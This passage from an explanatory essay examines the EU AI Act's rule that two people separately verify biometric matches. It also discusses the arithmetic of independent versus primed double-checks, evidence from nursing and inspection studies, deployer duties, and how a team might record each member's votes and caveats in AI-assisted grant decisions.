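The Act makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. An agency can't exempt itself, but police and border forces are among the most likely users of such software, so the exception could cover many of the cases where the rule would matter most. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, exempt police forces still may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because software matched that person's face in recorded footage.

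*Recital 73* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the rule. The two checkers may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital adds that the check shouldn't cause unnecessary delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, those logs must identify the people who verified the result.

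The rule applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a later deadline, in August 2030, for some systems intended for public authorities.

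One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By then the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Organisations therefore have little official guidance on what counts as a separate check.

### Why "separately" matters

Suppose each checker catches 60% of false matches. The benefit of a second checker depends on what she knows and which matches are hard.

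| Arrangement | Calculation | False matches that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0.4 | 40% |
| Two checkers with independent errors | 0.4 × 0.4 | 16% |
| The second sees the first's approval and catches only 30% of what the first missed | 0.4 × 0.7 | 28% |
| Two separate checkers, but half the false matches are lookalikes | 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.7² | 25% |

If the second checker works independently, she stops 24 of every 100 false matches. If she has seen her colleague's approval, she stops 12.

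The last row assumes that each checker catches 90% of the easy false matches and 30% of the lookalikes, which still averages 60%. Neither sees the other's answer, but the same faces are hard for both. Both checkers also know that the software proposed the match, and no procedure can hide this because the match is what they have to verify.

Requiring two confirmations also loses some true matches. If two independent checkers each wrongly reject 10% of true matches, both will confirm only 81% of them. That loss may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest, but it is serious when the police are looking for a missing child.

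The 30% in the table is an assumption, and the closest experiment didn't find such a large drop. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. Second inspectors who could see a colleague's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. A script produced the marks. It marked every target in the first three-quarters of the session and none of the nine in the last quarter. Second inspectors found 34% of those nine, and people working alone found 36%.

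Pairs found 67% of the targets in this part of the session, and 70% in a separate experiment where second inspectors never saw any marks. The similar totals don't show that sharing results is harmless, because Cymek calculated the pairs' scores by combining the second inspectors' finds with those of real first inspectors, whose marks the second inspectors had never seen. A missing mark is also a weaker signal than a colleague's explicit approval. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors.

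### Two signatures or two checks

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, but the results are not encouraging. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research that found only about 1% of double-checks were fully independent. "Primed" checks, in which the second nurse already knows the first one's answer, brought no significant benefit. Nurses may also leave the responsibility to each other, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

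*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes a rule requiring two nurses to sign for each medicine. The researchers called the resulting checks "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

A log with two names can't show that two people looked carefully. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether oversight works. The first is a checklist, which lets an auditor confirm cheaply that staff have had training and that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone would notice a mistake. The second is to watch people at work and count the errors they catch, which costs far more.

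An organisation could plant known false matches among the real ones and count how many get past both checkers, much as airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. With about 190 planted matches under each arrangement, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 16% got past under one arrangement and 28% under the other.

### Duties for organisations, not for members

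The two-person rule is narrow. The Act's other duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Provider |
| Enable overseers to remain aware of the risk of overreliance | Provider |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer |
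| Monitor the system, report serious risks and suspend its use if necessary | Deployer |
| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Deployer |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them | Deployer |

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the deployer is generally the organisation, and that a system doesn't stop being high-risk because a person makes the final choice. Article 26 of the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so a deployer could name one overseer or give five people the job together. If the five fail, the Act doesn't determine which of them is responsible.

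A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made claims about harm from AI easier to prove, but it would not have settled this question either. The European Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has no plans to replace it, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). A member's personal liability therefore still depends largely on national law.

The division between provider and deployer fits teams poorly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider has the duty to make overseers aware of overreliance, although overreliance happens inside the deployer's organisation and partly depends on how that organisation works. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't decide whether reviewers write down their own views before they see the score, which probably matters more.

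The high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the foundation's grant scores. Langer and colleagues list education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the high-risk areas, but not private grants to organisations.

Colorado's child protection rule, which Connell reproduces, regulates team meetings. A supervisor must approve each decision the same day, and the team's notes must justify the decision. A family that complains can therefore find out who approved the decision and read the reasons. Under the EU AI Act, the family would learn that AI was used to help make the decision, but the organisation wouldn't have to name who approved it.

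Neither of these Colorado requirements specifies when team members should see a risk score. A supervisor with many decisions to approve by the end of the day may also sign them with little review. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) doesn't count rubber-stamping an AI's output as meaningful oversight.

### A record of who thought what

The automatic logs that the EU AI Act requires mostly record what the software did. If members are to answer for their own parts in a decision, the team also needs to record what each member did.

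| What to record | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| Each member's view before discussion | Whether several people judged the case or one did and the rest agreed |
| The AI's advice, and who saw it when | Whose judgment the advice could have influenced |
| Changes of mind, with reasons | Whether a fact, a colleague or the AI changed the vote |
| Dissent | Who objected, and to what |
| Caveats | What has to remain true for the decision to make sense |
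| Who authorised the decision, and what they had read | Whether that person knew about the objections and caveats |

Here is how the first four items might look for the clinic's application, in the week-long procedure described earlier. The votes are invented.

| Reviewer | Monday, alone | Wednesday, after sharing facts | Thursday, after seeing the AI's score | Reason for the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
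| Lisbon 1 | Fund | Fund | Fund | – |
| Lisbon 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Fund | The score relied on old accounts |
| Warsaw 1 | Can't tell | Fund | Refuse | The score was so low |
| Warsaw 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | – |
| Toronto | Fund | Fund | Fund | – |

The vote was three to two in favour of funding on both Wednesday and Thursday. Minutes that gave only the totals would suggest that the AI had no influence, although two people changed their votes after seeing its score. Their reasons also differ in quality. Lisbon 2 found a flaw in the score that the others can check, while Warsaw 1 deferred to the score.

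Records often leave such things out, and some of the Colorado teams' notes omitted the risk score. Reconstructing them later is a poor substitute. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight as the best one possible. Members should therefore write their entries at the time, in software that prevents anyone from changing them afterwards.

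### Caveats that disappear before approval

A decision often passes through several summaries before someone approves it. Suppose the Toronto reviewer recommends that the foundation fund the clinic if the manager of the applicant's earlier clinic joins the new one. An AI summarises this as "the applicant has run a similar clinic well". The summary omits the condition, so the arbiter who reads it approves the grant even though the manager has retired.

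Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss "qualification attrition". Each person or system along the way may do a reasonable job and still leave the signer unaware of what the recommendation depended on. If each of three successive summaries keeps 80% of the caveats, only about half (0.8³ = 51%) reach the signer. Length isn't the main problem, since a long report can bury a crucial condition that a one-page summary could keep.

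Hill argues that adding another approval helps less than making sure the approver can see the assumptions, question them and refuse. This theory has no data to support it yet, but Hill suggests testing it by giving decision-makers the same analysis with and without its caveats.

The theory also reveals a weakness in the foundation's procedure. Hiding the reviewers' votes from the arbiter keeps her judgment independent, but it would also hide any conditions attached to those votes. The foundation could avoid this by giving her a separate list of the conditions, without names or votes.

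A more formal method is to record each premise of a decision and its status. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) describes software in which each premise is a draft, contested, committed or rejected. The software blocks a decision until every premise it depends on is committed. An expert can override the block, but the log records the risk. In Jain's example, a physics teacher wants to move a student on to harder material because the student scored 85% in routine drills. The student can't explain the idea behind the drills, so the premise that drill scores indicate understanding becomes contested, and the teacher has to test it before going on. At the clinic, the premise that the manager will return would have stayed a draft until someone phoned her.

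Jain's proposal is also untested, and it involves one expert and one assistant. In a team, someone has to decide when a premise is committed. Taking a majority vote on each premise is risky because, as in the discursive dilemma, the team could approve a grant that every member wants to refuse. Jain also leaves open how to represent conflicts that people can't resolve. A team could at least record which premises each member accepts, and still vote on the grant itself.

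### What a record costs

If five reviewers each spend ten extra minutes keeping records on each application, a foundation with 1,000 applications a year needs about 830 more hours of their work. The foundation might keep full records only for close or unusually important decisions.

Records can also make people defensive. Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI had found, and a reviewer who expects similar treatment may prefer to record agreement with the AI. She may hide her doubts, or list every possible caveat to protect herself, which makes the important one harder to find. Hill mentions defensive documentation, delay and information overload as possible drawbacks. A partial remedy is to ask each member only for the conditions that would change her vote, much as Jain's system would show only the premises that could change the decision.

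A record of first votes would also let managers rank their staff. A team needs some of this information to weight its members' votes by accuracy, but small samples are misleading. If two reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their scores after 20 separate decisions will differ by at least 15 percentage points about 39% of the time. An employer that gave the records to an AI agent for performance management would also create another high-risk use, according to Data Protection Report.

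It is hard to say how long teams should keep the records. Six months, the Act's minimum for automatic logs, is too short to learn from many decisions. Warren and colleagues needed 39 months to see which women in their study had developed cancer. But keeping members' names beside their votes for longer also gives an organisation more time to use them for other purposes. It could store the names separately, consult them only for a complaint or an audit, and keep the anonymous votes for longer. None of the studies described here measured how people vote when they know someone may later examine their first view, so any of these safeguards might be unnecessary or too weak.

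### Naming an owner

Many organisations name one person as the owner of a decision. This gives an applicant someone to ask, and the theorems about responsibility gaps formally support having a single decider. But it can also make the owner a convenient person to blame for failures she couldn't control.

Naming one owner may make everyone else less careful, but the evidence is indirect. *Lean back or lean in?*, a study of people working with robots, says that social loafing, or making less effort in a group, becomes likely when nobody can attribute a result to a particular member. Naming only the owner makes her part visible but not her colleagues'. People may also work harder when others can see their work. In Cymek's experiment, first inspectors who knew that a colleague would see their marks spent longer on each image than people working alone, although the difference wasn't quite statistically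 significant (p = 0.072).

If naming an owner makes the other reviewers even moderately less careful, the owner would find it hard to make up for it. Suppose each of the foundation's five reviewers independently has a 40% chance of noticing a serious flaw in an application. All five miss it 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵). If the foundation names one of them as the owner and the other four relax, so that each has only a 25% chance of noticing the flaw, all four miss it 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The owner would then need a 75% chance of noticing it, almost twice her chance before, to keep the team's miss rate at 7.8%.

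The foundation could reduce this risk by naming a person for each check as well as one for the decision. One reviewer would sign for the budget, another for the applicant's history and a third for the data behind the AI's score, and the decision's owner would sign for having read their findings. Reviewers could still raise problems outside their own check, but if the budget turned out to be wrong, the foundation would know whom to ask first.
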